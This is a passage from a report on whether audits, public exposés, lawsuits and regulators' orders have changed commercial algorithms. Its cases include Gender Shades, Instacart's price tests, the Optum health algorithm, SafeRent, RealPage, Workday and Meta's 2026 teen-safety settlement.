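The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, or roughly 28%, and the heaviest polluters accounted for most of the fall. Because the researchers had assigned plants to the two groups at random, the new audit rules almost certainly caused the reduction. The experiment could not cleanly separate the effects of randomly assigning auditors, paying them centrally, re-checking their work and giving them bonuses, so a city that copied only one of these measures might get a much smaller benefit.

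### Would the same reform work for algorithms?

The finding about auditors' honesty would probably apply in New York, where, as in Gujarat, the company being audited hires the auditor and wants to meet a well-known threshold. New York could collect fees from employers, assign auditors at random and have a second auditor repeat a sample of the calculations from the original data. Re-checking would be harder than measuring a smokestack again, because the second auditor would need the vendor's records. If those records had been falsified, both auditors would get the same wrong answer.

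The fall in pollution is less likely to have a parallel in hiring. Gujarat's regulator could fine plants or shut them down for exceeding a legal limit, so honest audits made penalties more likely. Under Local Law 144, an employer with an honestly measured ratio of 0.60 has met its obligations once it posts the number. It might fear a discrimination suit, but the federal government's retreat from disparate impact has weakened that threat.

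More honest audits could reduce the number of audits. The plants in Gujarat could not declare themselves out of scope, but a New York employer can do so by giving a tool's score less weight. If auditors became stricter, employers with the worst tools would have the most to gain from this. The city would need to settle which employers the law covers before changing who pays for the audits.

The auditors also measure different things. Less smoke from a chimney means cleaner air for the people nearby, but a higher impact ratio doesn't always mean that more people get jobs, since an employer can raise the ratio by selecting a smaller share of applicants from the most-selected group.

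### Europe's audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act has a broader audit requirement and a stronger regulator to enforce it. The largest online platforms and search engines must undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at their own expense. The auditor assesses whether the platform has met its duties under the act, rather than calculating one ratio. These duties include assessing risks to society and explaining how the platform recommends content.

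The platform still chooses and pays the auditor, but the act limits the relationship. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous year, can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises. If the opinion is not fully positive, the auditor must recommend improvements, and the platform has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry them out or why it won't.

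Most platforms published their first audit reports in late 2024. Several received negative overall opinions, so paid auditors were willing to criticize their clients. But a single failed duty can make the overall opinion negative, so it is a poor guide to how a platform treats its users. An auditor can also confirm that a company has written a risk assessment without measuring whether the risk has fallen.

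There is little public evidence that any of these audits changed a ranking or advertising system. The clearer changes came from the act's rules or from the European Commission. Platforms introduced feeds that don't rely on personal profiling because the act requires them. In 2024 TikTok withdrew a program in Europe that rewarded people for watching videos, after the Commission opened an investigation and threatened to suspend the program. Audits may have contributed to less visible changes, but a platform's report that it has carried out a recommendation doesn't confirm a change until someone measures the results.

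### Why require audits at all?

Supporters of mandatory audits can point out that New York tested a weak version. The law has no minimum ratio, no public register and no reliable way to identify the employers it covers, and the city barely enforced it. The law's failure doesn't show that a stronger one would fail. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit audits to the regulator in a standard format, that the regulator publish them in one place, and that old versions stay available. These changes would be inexpensive and would at least let researchers see whether the ratios improve.

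The law was weak, but it was still useful. Before it, the public had almost no figures on how commercial hiring tools treated different groups. Researchers now have results from 116 audits. Some employers published low ratios even though they could probably have avoided doing so. Others may have repaired or dropped a tool after seeing a draft, which no study of published reports would detect. The law also created work for specialist auditors, who would be needed under any stricter law.

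A stricter law could attach consequences to audit results. Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 1, 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Such a prohibition gives employers a reason to act on a bad ratio, whereas an audit requirement alone mostly produces information. Without audits, though, applicants have to discover violations themselves.

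The main objection is that a weak audit can be worse than none. Critics call an audit "audit-washing" when it gives a company a reputation for fairness it hasn't earned. Gerchick and colleagues found several examples. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured no biases influenced its screening features, but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" although demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

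The more often auditors pass biased tools, the more misleading a pass is. Suppose half of all hiring tools are biased. If auditors pass 95% of the fair tools and 20% of the biased ones, a tool that passes has an 83% chance of being fair. If they instead pass 90% of the biased ones, the chance is only 51%, barely higher than the 50% chance before the audit. An applicant who sees only that a tool passed can't tell which kind of auditor passed it.

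The harm from audit-washing depends on who believes the result. Few applicants in New York find an audit, so few can be falsely reassured by one. Employers are more likely to read audits when choosing a vendor, and if a judge or regulator accepted one as evidence of fairness, a rejected applicant would find it harder to win a case. The city could reduce the harm without waiting for better audits by barring companies from advertising a tool as unbiased when the auditor has calculated only a table of ratios.

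## Do companies change their algorithms after a public exposé?

*Gender Shades*, published by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru in February 2018, is the best-known audit of commercial algorithms. No law required it, and no company paid for it. In May 2017 Buolamwini, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested three products that classify a person's sex from a photograph. IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, sold them to software developers. She tested them on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe, with roughly even numbers of men and women and of lighter and darker faces. All three products misclassified darker-skinned women most often.

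This exposé is one of the few to get a second measurement. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the gap between each product's error rates for the groups it served worst and best.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 (percentage points) | Gap in August 2018 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
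| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |

The three named companies' error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Their error rates for lighter-skinned men, already very low, stayed the same or fell slightly, so the companies did not narrow the gap by making their systems less accurate for that group.

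### Warning the companies first

The researchers borrowed their procedure from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw often tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. On December 19, 2017, they sent the three companies a version of the paper that left out the companies' names. The *New York Times* covered the results on February 9, and the published paper named all three. IBM released a new version 66 days after the private notice. Microsoft and Face++ took about six months and released theirs a day apart.

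This practice, called coordinated disclosure, is easier to justify for security flaws than for bias. A period of secrecy protects users from a security flaw because the flaw becomes more dangerous once criminals know about it, whereas a biased model keeps making errors that harm people whether or not the bias is public, and delay prolongs that harm. Advance notice lets a company point out mistakes in the audit and start fixing the problem. But the company can also use the time to tune its product to the test, which is one reason to keep the test photographs private, as the researchers did until after the second test.

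Raji and Buolamwini think it also helped to name several competitors at once. If IBM fixes its product and Microsoft doesn't, developers can switch to IBM's. A company named alone has less reason to fear losing developers to a competitor.

### Did the audit cause the improvement?

Nobody ran the same test on Amazon's or Kairos's products in 2017, so their worse results in the later audit don't show that the named companies improved more. If Amazon's gap was 49 points in 2017, it improved as much as IBM without appearing in the first audit. The two companies also weren't a neutral comparison group. Raji and Buolamwini chose Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit, so it was already under some of the same pressure. They chose Amazon after news that police were using its software.

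The repairs may also have improved the software's results on this test more than its accuracy in everyday use. The companies never had the photographs, but the paper described them well enough for someone to build a similar set. IBM ran its own version of the audit, counting only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence, and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women. The follow-up found a rate of 17%.

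Police want the software to identify people, which is also a different task from guessing their sex. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, tested 189 algorithms that judge whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for White ones.

Publicity probably still made some difference. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, and the improvement was largest for the group the audit had highlighted. It is unknown how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

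The companies also had commercial reasons to make this repair. Overall error fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so paying customers got a better product. Some of the burden fell on other people. To improve its training data, IBM built a collection of faces from photographs on Flickr, whose users had never agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset.

In June 2020, during the protests for racial equality in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell to police until Congress passed a law. Critics had cited *Gender Shades* in their campaigns for two years by then, but the timing suggests that the protests mattered more than the paper.

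### Instacart's price tests

In each of five test sessions in September 2025, volunteers added the same groceries from the same store to their Instacart carts at the same time and took screenshots of the prices. The stores were in Seattle; Washington, D.C.; Saint Paul, Minnesota; and North Canton, Ohio. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), a joint study with Consumer Reports and the news organization More Perfect Union, reports 437 volunteers, of whom only 193 sent screenshots complete enough to use.

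About 74% of the items had more than one price. The highest price for an item was up to 23% above the lowest, and the difference for a whole basket averaged about 7%. A dozen eggs at one Washington store cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper.

Instacart had offered stores this kind of test since 2023, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). The company ended the tests less than two weeks after the study came out.

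| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October–November 2025 | The researchers question the companies, and Instacart says its tests of Target prices have ended |
| December 9 | The study appears, and a US senator announces a bill against personalized prices |
| December 17 | Reuters reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating Instacart's pricing tool |
| December 18 | Instacart agrees to refund $60 million in a separate FTC case about delivery fees and subscriptions |
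| December 22 | Instacart ends all tests of item prices |

At least 12 members of Congress also wrote to Instacart or the FTC in those two weeks, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. The FTC had asked specifically about Eversight, the software that ran the tests, according to Godoy's *Instacart ends AI-driven price experiments after criticism*. So nobody outside the company can say whether angry shoppers, the FTC or the prospect of a new law persuaded it to end the tests. These pressures weren't independent, because the study prompted most of them.

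Stopping was also fairly cheap, since Instacart said only ten retail partners had used the tests, and carrying on could have cost it customers.

### Were the prices personal?

Instacart said it had assigned shoppers to the price groups at random and had not used personal data. It called the tests ordinary A/B testing, in which a company shows different versions of something to random groups and compares the results. The study's analysis is consistent with this, since age, race, sex, income and previous use of Instacart didn't predict who saw higher prices. However, a sample of 193 could have missed small differences.

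The investigators remained suspicious. In a talk also called *Same Cart Different Price*, Gardner and Gedye (2026) pointed to patents that describe sorting customers by income, age and purchase history. Instacart replied that patents use broad language to keep options open. A patent shows that a company thought of a practice, but it is weak evidence that the company used it.

Instacart also objected, reasonably, to the study's most quoted figure, a possible cost of $1,200 a year for a household of four. The figure is 7% of an annual grocery bill of $17,424, and 7% was the spread between cheap and expensive baskets. The $1,200 is therefore the gap between a household that always saw high prices and one that always saw low prices. Under random assignment, most households would see both high and low prices over the year.

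For the same reason, ending the tests may not have saved shoppers money on average. At the Seattle store, a box of crackers cost $3.99 for 8% of shoppers, $4.31 for another 8%, $4.69 for 22% and $4.89 for 62%, an average of about $4.73. Ending the test raised the average by 16 cents if the store's normal price was $4.89, but lowered it by 42 cents if the normal price was $4.31. Either way, shoppers benefit from being able to expect the same price as others in the same store, if the company is doing what it says.

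### Has anyone checked since?

After Instacart's announcement, stores and food brands could still test promotions and discounts, according to Consumer Reports, and Instacart has said that brands may use data on shoppers' behavior to decide on these. Charging everyone $5.00 and giving half of them a 50-cent coupon has the same effect on shoppers' bills as charging half of them $5.00 and the other half $4.50. Instacart's sales page for Eversight was also still online on the day the tests ended (SFist, 2025).

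As of early December 2026, no outside group seems to have published a repeat of the study. A useful repeat wouldn't need hundreds of volunteers. If a store still showed a second price to 10% of shoppers, a group of 30 people checking the same item at the same time would have a 96% chance of seeing both prices (1 − 0.9³⁰ − 0.1³⁰).

Officials have yet to receive most of the new information. In March the House Oversight Committee asked Instacart for documents on its pricing algorithms, including their effect on revenue and how they used customers' data (*Letter to Instacart*, 2026). In October the FTC (2026) opened a broader study of personalized pricing. Instacart is one of nine companies that must answer within 45 days of receiving an order, according to *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026). The FTC hasn't accused any of the nine of breaking the law.

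In mid-2026 Instacart promised that customers at the same store at the same time would always see the same item prices, and that it would never use personal information to set prices, though personalized coupons will continue. The promise is voluntary, and Instacart may soon have a new owner, since DoorDash plans to buy it for about $17 billion, according to Law360's *Tech Prices, Driver Networks Hang Over DoorDash Tie-Up*. But the promise is specific enough for outsiders to test, and if Instacart breaks it, the company could face an FTC case for deception. So far, the evidence that Instacart has changed is an announcement and the withdrawal of a service.

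### A health algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

Hospitals and insurers use algorithms to pick patients for programs that give extra care to people with complicated illnesses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one of these algorithms using a hospital's records. Unlike most outside auditors, they could see the algorithm's inputs, the patients' scores and what happened to the patients afterward.

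The algorithm scored patients by how much it predicted their care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. It didn't use race, but Black patients had lower costs than equally sick White patients, partly because they had less access to care, so the algorithm gave them lower scores. Among patients who scored just high enough to be considered automatically for the program, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients.

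The flaw was hard to spot because the algorithm was good at its stated task, predicting costs, and was about equally accurate for Black and White patients. An auditor who checked only that accuracy would have found nothing wrong. The researchers calculated that if the program had selected patients by how sick they were, the Black share of automatically selected patients would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%, with sicker Black patients replacing some healthier White patients.

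The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers then tried predicting a combination of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

This repair was measured on a large sample with the company's help, but the results show only what a revised model would do with past records. The study didn't name the manufacturer, but news reports identified it as Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. Optum replied that doctors were supposed to use the cost prediction alongside other information. New York's insurance and health regulators asked UnitedHealth in a letter to stop using the algorithm unless it could show that the algorithm didn't discriminate.

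No one seems to have published measurements of what happened next in the hospitals that had bought the product. A hospital can keep using the old version after the manufacturer offers a better one, and patients who have never heard of the program can't push for the change.

### Apple Card

In November 2019 a software developer, David Heinemeier Hansson, wrote on Twitter that his new Apple Card had a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, reported a similar difference in his household. The posts spread quickly, and within days New York's Department of Financial Services opened an inquiry into Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card.

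Comparing two people is a very small audit, and spouses can differ in ways that matter to a lender. A wife may have a long history of loans in her own name, while her husband has only been an authorized user on her cards. The bank assessed each applicant individually, so a couple who shared a home and a tax return could still be judged on different credit records.

The department published its findings in March 2021. It had analyzed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York and found no unlawful discrimination against women. Men and women with similar credit records had generally received similar terms. The department did criticize the bank's customer service and its failure to explain decisions clearly.

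The inquiry answered the legal question that the posts had raised, but women as a group may still have received lower limits than men. If women on average have lower incomes or shorter credit histories, a lender can treat similar applicants alike and still lend women less.

Even so, Apple and Goldman Sachs improved how they handled complaints about credit decisions after the accusation, and in 2021 Apple announced that couples could share one account and build credit together. The evidence of bias was far stronger for the health algorithm, yet no one has publicly confirmed a change for patients. A suspicion was enough to make Apple and Goldman Sachs act, but they were selling a new product to people with large audiences, and the patients whom the health algorithm passed over had no such audience.

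False alarms also take up regulators' time. The inquiry lasted 16 months, and the department could have spent some of that time investigating a lender with worse results. But nobody could have known at the start that the alarm was false without seeing the data. Explaining each decision when it was made might have prevented most of the trouble.

### Exposés that changed nothing

Some companies dispute the finding. In 2016 ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a commercial score that many US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Among defendants who didn't go on to reoffend, the score had labeled 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of White ones. The vendor, Northpointe, answered that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Both claims were correct, but they relied on different measures of fairness, and an imperfect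 score generally can't meet both when the groups reoffend at different rates. Courts went on using the score, even though the investigation became one of the most famous in the field.

The vendor faced little pressure to change its algorithm, because its customers were courts and defendants couldn't choose a different score. It also had a respectable technical argument, which IBM and Microsoft lacked, because no definition of fairness makes misclassifying a third of darker-skinned women acceptable.

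Other campaigns succeed only after years of work. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 campaigns to get algorithms abandoned. Arkansas's health program for people with low incomes used an algorithm to cut disabled people's hours of home care. Officials resisted the complaints, and the state dropped the algorithm three years later, after a state court had invalidated it. In Jordan, critics attacked an algorithm that decides which families get cash aid, but it was still running when the study came out.

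Of the 40 algorithms, 24 were no longer in use and 16 still were. That 60% is not the success rate of campaigns in general, and Johnson and colleagues don't present it as one. They chose cases partly because there was enough public material to build a timeline, and successful campaigns probably leave more of it, such as court rulings, official statements and retrospective articles. A campaign that a company ignores may leave only one news story.

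The distortion can be large. Suppose 20 of 100 campaigns succeed, and 60% of the successes but only 10% of the failures leave enough material to study. A researcher will then find 12 successes and 8 failures, and the success rate will look like 60% when it is 20%.

Discussions of audits also repeat the same few successes, which may lead readers to conclude that exposure usually works. *Gender Shades* is a standard example, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) pairs it with Twitter's automatic photo cropping. In 2020, users noticed that the cropping software often seemed to prefer white faces to Black ones. Twitter studied the problem, changed how it displayed photos and offered prizes to outsiders who found more bias.

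However, a broader review found it "fairly uncommon" for audits to lead to results such as a redesigned product, a recall or a new company policy. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 341 academic papers on audits from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, regulators, law firms and others. Many academic audits don't target a particular company's conduct, though, so their lack of impact is weak evidence about well-publicized exposés that name a company.

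Some successes also go unreported, as when a company fixes its model during the notice period and the researchers lose interest. Instacart's tests of Target prices had ended before the study appeared, and they might have gone unreported without the study's other findings.

Researchers also choose which algorithms to audit. *WEIRD Audits?* (2024) reviewed audits of public-facing algorithms and found that, in each year since 2018, more than two-thirds looked for distortion, such as misleading search results. Search engines and recommendation systems have become the most common subjects. Tenant-screening scores are harder for outsiders to see than search results, which anyone can get by typing a query. So even a complete record of published audits would reveal little about how tenant-screening companies respond to exposure.

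For a fairer estimate, researchers could list every exposé published in a given year, such as 2027, before anyone knows how the companies will react. They would then repeat each test a year later, and test similar companies at both dates. They would have to plan for the repeat tests from the start. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) tried to reproduce earlier audits and found that the platform had changed too much for old software to work. Some auditors had also withheld the videos TikTok recommended to them, so nobody can tell whether the algorithm has changed since then or only the videos have.

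## Do lawsuits and regulators' orders change algorithms?

Unlike researchers who expose a biased algorithm, a court can make the company open its files and change its software. Regulators such as the FTC can also demand records, and they often settle with a company on terms that a court will enforce.

### What a lawsuit adds

In an American civil case, the plaintiff files a complaint and the company usually asks the judge to dismiss it. If the judge refuses, the case enters discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Discovery can give a plaintiff evidence that no black-box audit could, such as the scores a model gave real applicants or managers' emails about a fault. If the plaintiff wins, the court can award damages and issue an injunction ordering the company to do or stop doing something. The two sides can also agree on terms and ask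 the judge to enter them as a consent judgment. A company that breaks either kind of order risks punishment for contempt of court.

A plaintiff needs facts to survive a motion to dismiss, but gets most of the facts about an algorithm in discovery, which comes later. Whether a case reaches discovery can therefore depend on an outside audit.

### Secrecy, arbitration and immunity

Companies often argue that their models are trade secrets. A judge can limit access to the lawyers and their experts, which helps the plaintiff but keeps the evidence from everyone else. Some courts have accepted full secrecy. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a COMPAS score at sentencing although the defendant could not find out how the software had weighed his record.

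Courts can also hold an algorithm's secrecy against whoever relies on it. Houston's school district used a vendor's secret formula to judge its teachers. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go forward because they had no way to check their scores, and the district then agreed not to fire teachers over scores they couldn't verify. But this argument works only against governments, since the constitutional right to due process doesn't bind a private lender or landlord.

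Arbitration clauses block many cases against private companies. They send disputes to a private arbitrator and usually forbid customers to join together in a class action. The Supreme Court has enforced them since 2011, even when each claim is tiny. Suppose a pricing algorithm overcharges a million customers by $40 each. A $40 million class action would attract lawyers, but few customers will go through arbitration for $40. If 500 do and all of them win, the company pays $20,000. Arbitration is also private, so the other customers may never learn about the overcharge.

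Arbitration clauses can backfire on companies. In 2020 a judge ordered DoorDash to arbitrate individually with more than 5,000 couriers, as its contract required, at a cost of about $9.5 million in filing fees. The clauses also generally bind only people who agreed to them, and a rental applicant may have no contract with the screening company that scores them for a landlord.

Online platforms can also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. Courts have often extended this protection to algorithms that recommend posts, on the grounds that choosing what to show people is part of publishing. A lender can't normally use this defense for a credit score because the score is its own work.

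Recent plaintiffs have tried to avoid Section 230 by suing over a platform's design or its statements about safety instead of its users' posts. This approach worked with juries in 2026. One jury awarded about $6 million to a single social media user (Ortutay, 2026). Another found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law, with a penalty of up to $375 million, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*. Meta said it would appeal.

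### A survey of 168 cases

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examines how much access to evidence matters. It covers 168 legal cases about algorithms from 19 countries between 2012 and 2025, and records how much evidence the challengers had obtained in each.

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Unresolved | Success rate among resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
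| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

In the resolved cases, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had some access to evidence, and in 1 of the 11 where they had none. That one case involved a California benefits system that locked out large numbers of people, and public outcry reversed it rather than evidence. Explanations seemed to make no difference. In four cases a company or agency explained its decision in detail but the challengers got no evidence, and all four challenges failed.

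Much of the gap comes from how cases enter the survey. Lawyers turn down clients whose claims they can't prove, and plaintiffs may drop a case when discovery reveals nothing wrong. Stewart acknowledges both problems and doesn't claim that access caused the successes. The survey also drew on regulators' published enforcement actions, including consent decrees and formal findings, which are successes almost by definition. Government agencies and well-funded public interest groups account for 85 of the resolved cases and had evidence in all of them.

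Stewart's definitions of access widen the gap further. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the algorithm, and no access if their claims stayed general. Plaintiffs with only general claims would probably lose even with access. A single researcher did all the coding. Stewart recoded 50 cases two weeks later and got the same answer on access for 47 of them, but a second person might still have judged them differently.

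The unresolved cases could also change the success rates considerably. If every unresolved case with access failed and every one without access succeeded, the rates would be 72% with access and 64% without. That outcome is very unlikely, but 11 resolved cases are too few to establish much.

All six failures that Stewart describes as having full access were suits against online platforms that ended before discovery, so the plaintiffs never saw the companies' internal records. Stewart seems wrong to write that they had fully examined the algorithms and lost because of Section 230. In one of the suits, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the Supreme Court relied on anti-terrorism law, not Section 230. These cases suggest that immunity prevents people from getting evidence, not that evidence failed to help them.

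The survey's most serious limitation for the people an algorithm affects is that it doesn't record whether the algorithm changed. A case counts as a success if it led to a judgment, an injunction, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000. One success was the EEOC's $365,000 settlement with iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company. An applicant its software had rejected reapplied with a later date of birth and got an interview. The company paid the rejected applicants, but it had already stopped hiring tutors in the United States, so it had no American hiring process to change.

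Stewart proposes letting people run this kind of test without suing. A person rejected by an algorithm could submit up to 50 altered versions of her application and see how the score changed. In Stewart's example, a 58-year-old woman changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and her score rises from 0.42 to 0.71, above the cutoff of 0.60. The employer would then have to justify the difference. A dishonest company could score the test applications more fairly than real ones, as it could during an audit, so Stewart would add surprise inspections and penalties.

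### SafeRent's tenant scores

In 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts with a voucher that helped pay her rent, applied for an apartment. SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, gave her a score of 324. The building's managers required at least 443 and refused her, although she had references from a landlord she had paid on time for years.

Louis and others sued. They argued that the score counted old debts unrelated to rent but ignored the voucher, which guaranteed much of the landlord's income. They said this hurt Black and Hispanic applicants most. SafeRent replied that it didn't make housing decisions. In 2023 the judge allowed claims under the Fair Housing Act to go forward anyway.

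The case settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million, and SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing. It agreed that for five years it would not give landlords its score for applicants using vouchers. If it develops a new score for these applicants, an outside organization acceptable to the plaintiffs has to validate it first.

Withdrawing the score probably helps voucher holders, since the score had little merit. But landlords can still read an applicant's credit and eviction records and refuse her for the same debts. Finding out whether voucher holders now get more apartments would require comparing landlords' decisions before and after the change, not just confirming that SafeRent complied.

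### RealPage's rent-setting software

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the Justice Department and several states sued it, alleging that competing landlords supplied confidential lease data, which the software used to recommend rents to all of them. Landlords could then raise rents together without speaking to one another.

The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that buildings using pricing software raised rents more in booms and cut them more in slumps, which well-informed landlords might do without coordinating. They also found signs of coordination, and estimated that it added about $25 a month to the rent of an affected apartment. In 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated the cost at about $70 a month. Both estimates depend on assumptions about what rents would have been under normal competition.

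Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to several limits:

- The software may not use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent.
- RealPage may train its models on such data only once the data is at least 12 months old.
- RealPage must remove or redesign features that discouraged landlords from cutting rents.
- A court-appointed monitor checks compliance.

RealPage paid no penalty to the Justice Department and admitted no wrongdoing. In a separate class action by renters, more than two dozen landlords agreed to pay over $141 million, including $50 million from Greystar, the largest of them.

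The terms are specific enough for a monitor to check, but none requires rents to fall. Year-old data may still be quite informative. If a competitor charged $2,000 a year ago and public listings show that local rents have risen 3%, the software can estimate the competitor's current rent at about $2,060. Redesigning the features that discouraged rent cuts could matter more, because it may change how landlords use recommendations.

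Even a real benefit would be hard to detect. A saving of $25 on a rent of $1,800 is 1.4%, and rents often change by more than that in a year. The natural comparison, with similar buildings that never used the software, might hide part of the effect. Calder-Wang and Kim found that widespread use of the software raised rents in those buildings too, so those rents might also fall after the settlement.

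### Workday's hiring software

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many employers use to sort applicants. Every employer turned him down, one of them in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday denies the claims and says employers make the decisions.

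In 2024 the judge ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers if they had given it part of the job of rejecting applicants. The ruling applies to vendors, which have no duties under New York City's hiring-audit law. In 2025 the judge let applicants aged 40 and over join a collective action on the age claim. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period the case covers.

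Neither ruling determined whether the software discriminates or required Workday to change it. The suit may still have led vendors and employers to test their tools more carefully, though a change in Workday's rejection rates alone couldn't show that.

### Orders to delete a model

A company that trains a model on unlawfully obtained data can still benefit from the model after deleting the data. Since 2019 the FTC has therefore sometimes ordered companies to delete the model as well. Losing the model can be a much heavier penalty than a fine.

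Everalbum used photos that customers stored in its app, Ever, to develop face recognition. In 2021 it agreed to an order to delete the models it had built from them. By then it had closed the app, renamed itself Paravision and replaced those models with a newer one, which it said didn't use Ever customers' photos.

In 2023 the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for security and ordered it to delete the images and models involved. Staff had followed, searched or accused innocent customers after false matches, which were more likely in mostly Black and Asian neighborhoods. But Rite Aid had stopped using the system in 2020, and it closed its last stores in 2025.

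These orders are legally binding, and a company that violates one risks large fines, but they are hard to enforce. The company typically swears that it has deleted the model, and outsiders can't easily confirm that no copy remains on a customer's or contractor's server. If the company kept honest training records, an investigator could use them to check whether a new model was built from the old one. The Everalbum and Rite Aid orders don't show how a company would behave if it had to delete a model its business depended on.

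Deletion also punishes a company for how it got its data, and does little to control how its next model will treat people. Rite Aid, for example, could have bought a lawfully trained system that misidentified the same customers.

### Meta's settlement over young users

In 2023 a group of states sued Meta, alleging that it had designed Instagram and Facebook to encourage compulsive use by children and teenagers, misled the public about the risks, and collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. The trial began on August 18, 2026, with four states going first. Meta settled on August 26 without admitting wrongdoing, and the judge approved the agreement within hours, according to WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*.

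News reports give the sum as either $17.1 billion or about $18 billion, depending on whether they include Texas. The main agreement, with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, is for up to $17.1 billion, and Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). Only $12.1 billion of the main agreement is guaranteed, to be paid over ten years (Rijo, *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*, 2026), and the rest depends on Meta's rivals.

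| Feature | Rule for users under 18 |
|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram combined, not counting long videos |
| Night use | No access from midnight to 6 a.m., except to messages |
| Notifications | Off from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours |
| Feed | An option to see posts from friends and followed accounts in order of time |
| Likes | Counts hidden by default |
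| Filters | None that imitate cosmetic surgery |

A parent can lift the daily limit and the night block. Ortutay and Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *Time limits and a midnight cutoff* that the rules apply only in the United States.

The agreement took effect on August 27, 2026. Meta has until late December to offer the alternative feed, until late February 2027 to make most of the other product changes, and until late August 2027 to introduce new age checks. As of early December 2026, these changes are still promises, although a court can enforce them.

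Meta's settlement with the states keeps the recommendation algorithm as the default. Teenagers can switch to a chronological feed, but few may do so. At trial, the states accused the head of Instagram of promoting "Take a Break", a feature that nudged young users to close the app, when few teenagers used it. Jennifer King of Stanford University pointed out to Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, that the settlement also leaves infinite scroll unchanged. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified for the states, objects that the deal lets Meta define harm and limits teenagers' hours without changing what they see.

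The most precise rule concerns a different algorithm, the one that estimates a user's age. In the first year, Meta's own methods may mistake no more than 14% of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults, and no more than 7% of those aged 13 to 15. An auditor can measure whether Meta meets these limits, as with the limits on ad delivery in its earlier housing settlement.

The settlement sets no limit on the opposite mistake, treating adults as teenagers, although those adults can appeal. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objects that the age checks threaten everyone's privacy and anonymity, and points out that some teenagers use social media for schoolwork or activism. To loosen the rules, a teenager has to link her account to a parent's, which lets the parent see whom she is connected to and who sends her messages. The settlement may therefore protect some teenagers but harm others, such as gay teenagers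 with hostile parents.

### Who checks Meta, and what its rivals do

Meta and a committee of up to six attorney general offices will jointly choose an independent auditor. Meta can't pick a lenient auditor on its own, as a New York employer can, but it can refuse one it considers too strict. The auditor can see raw data and internal documents, interview staff, and take concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta has to write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations aren't binding.

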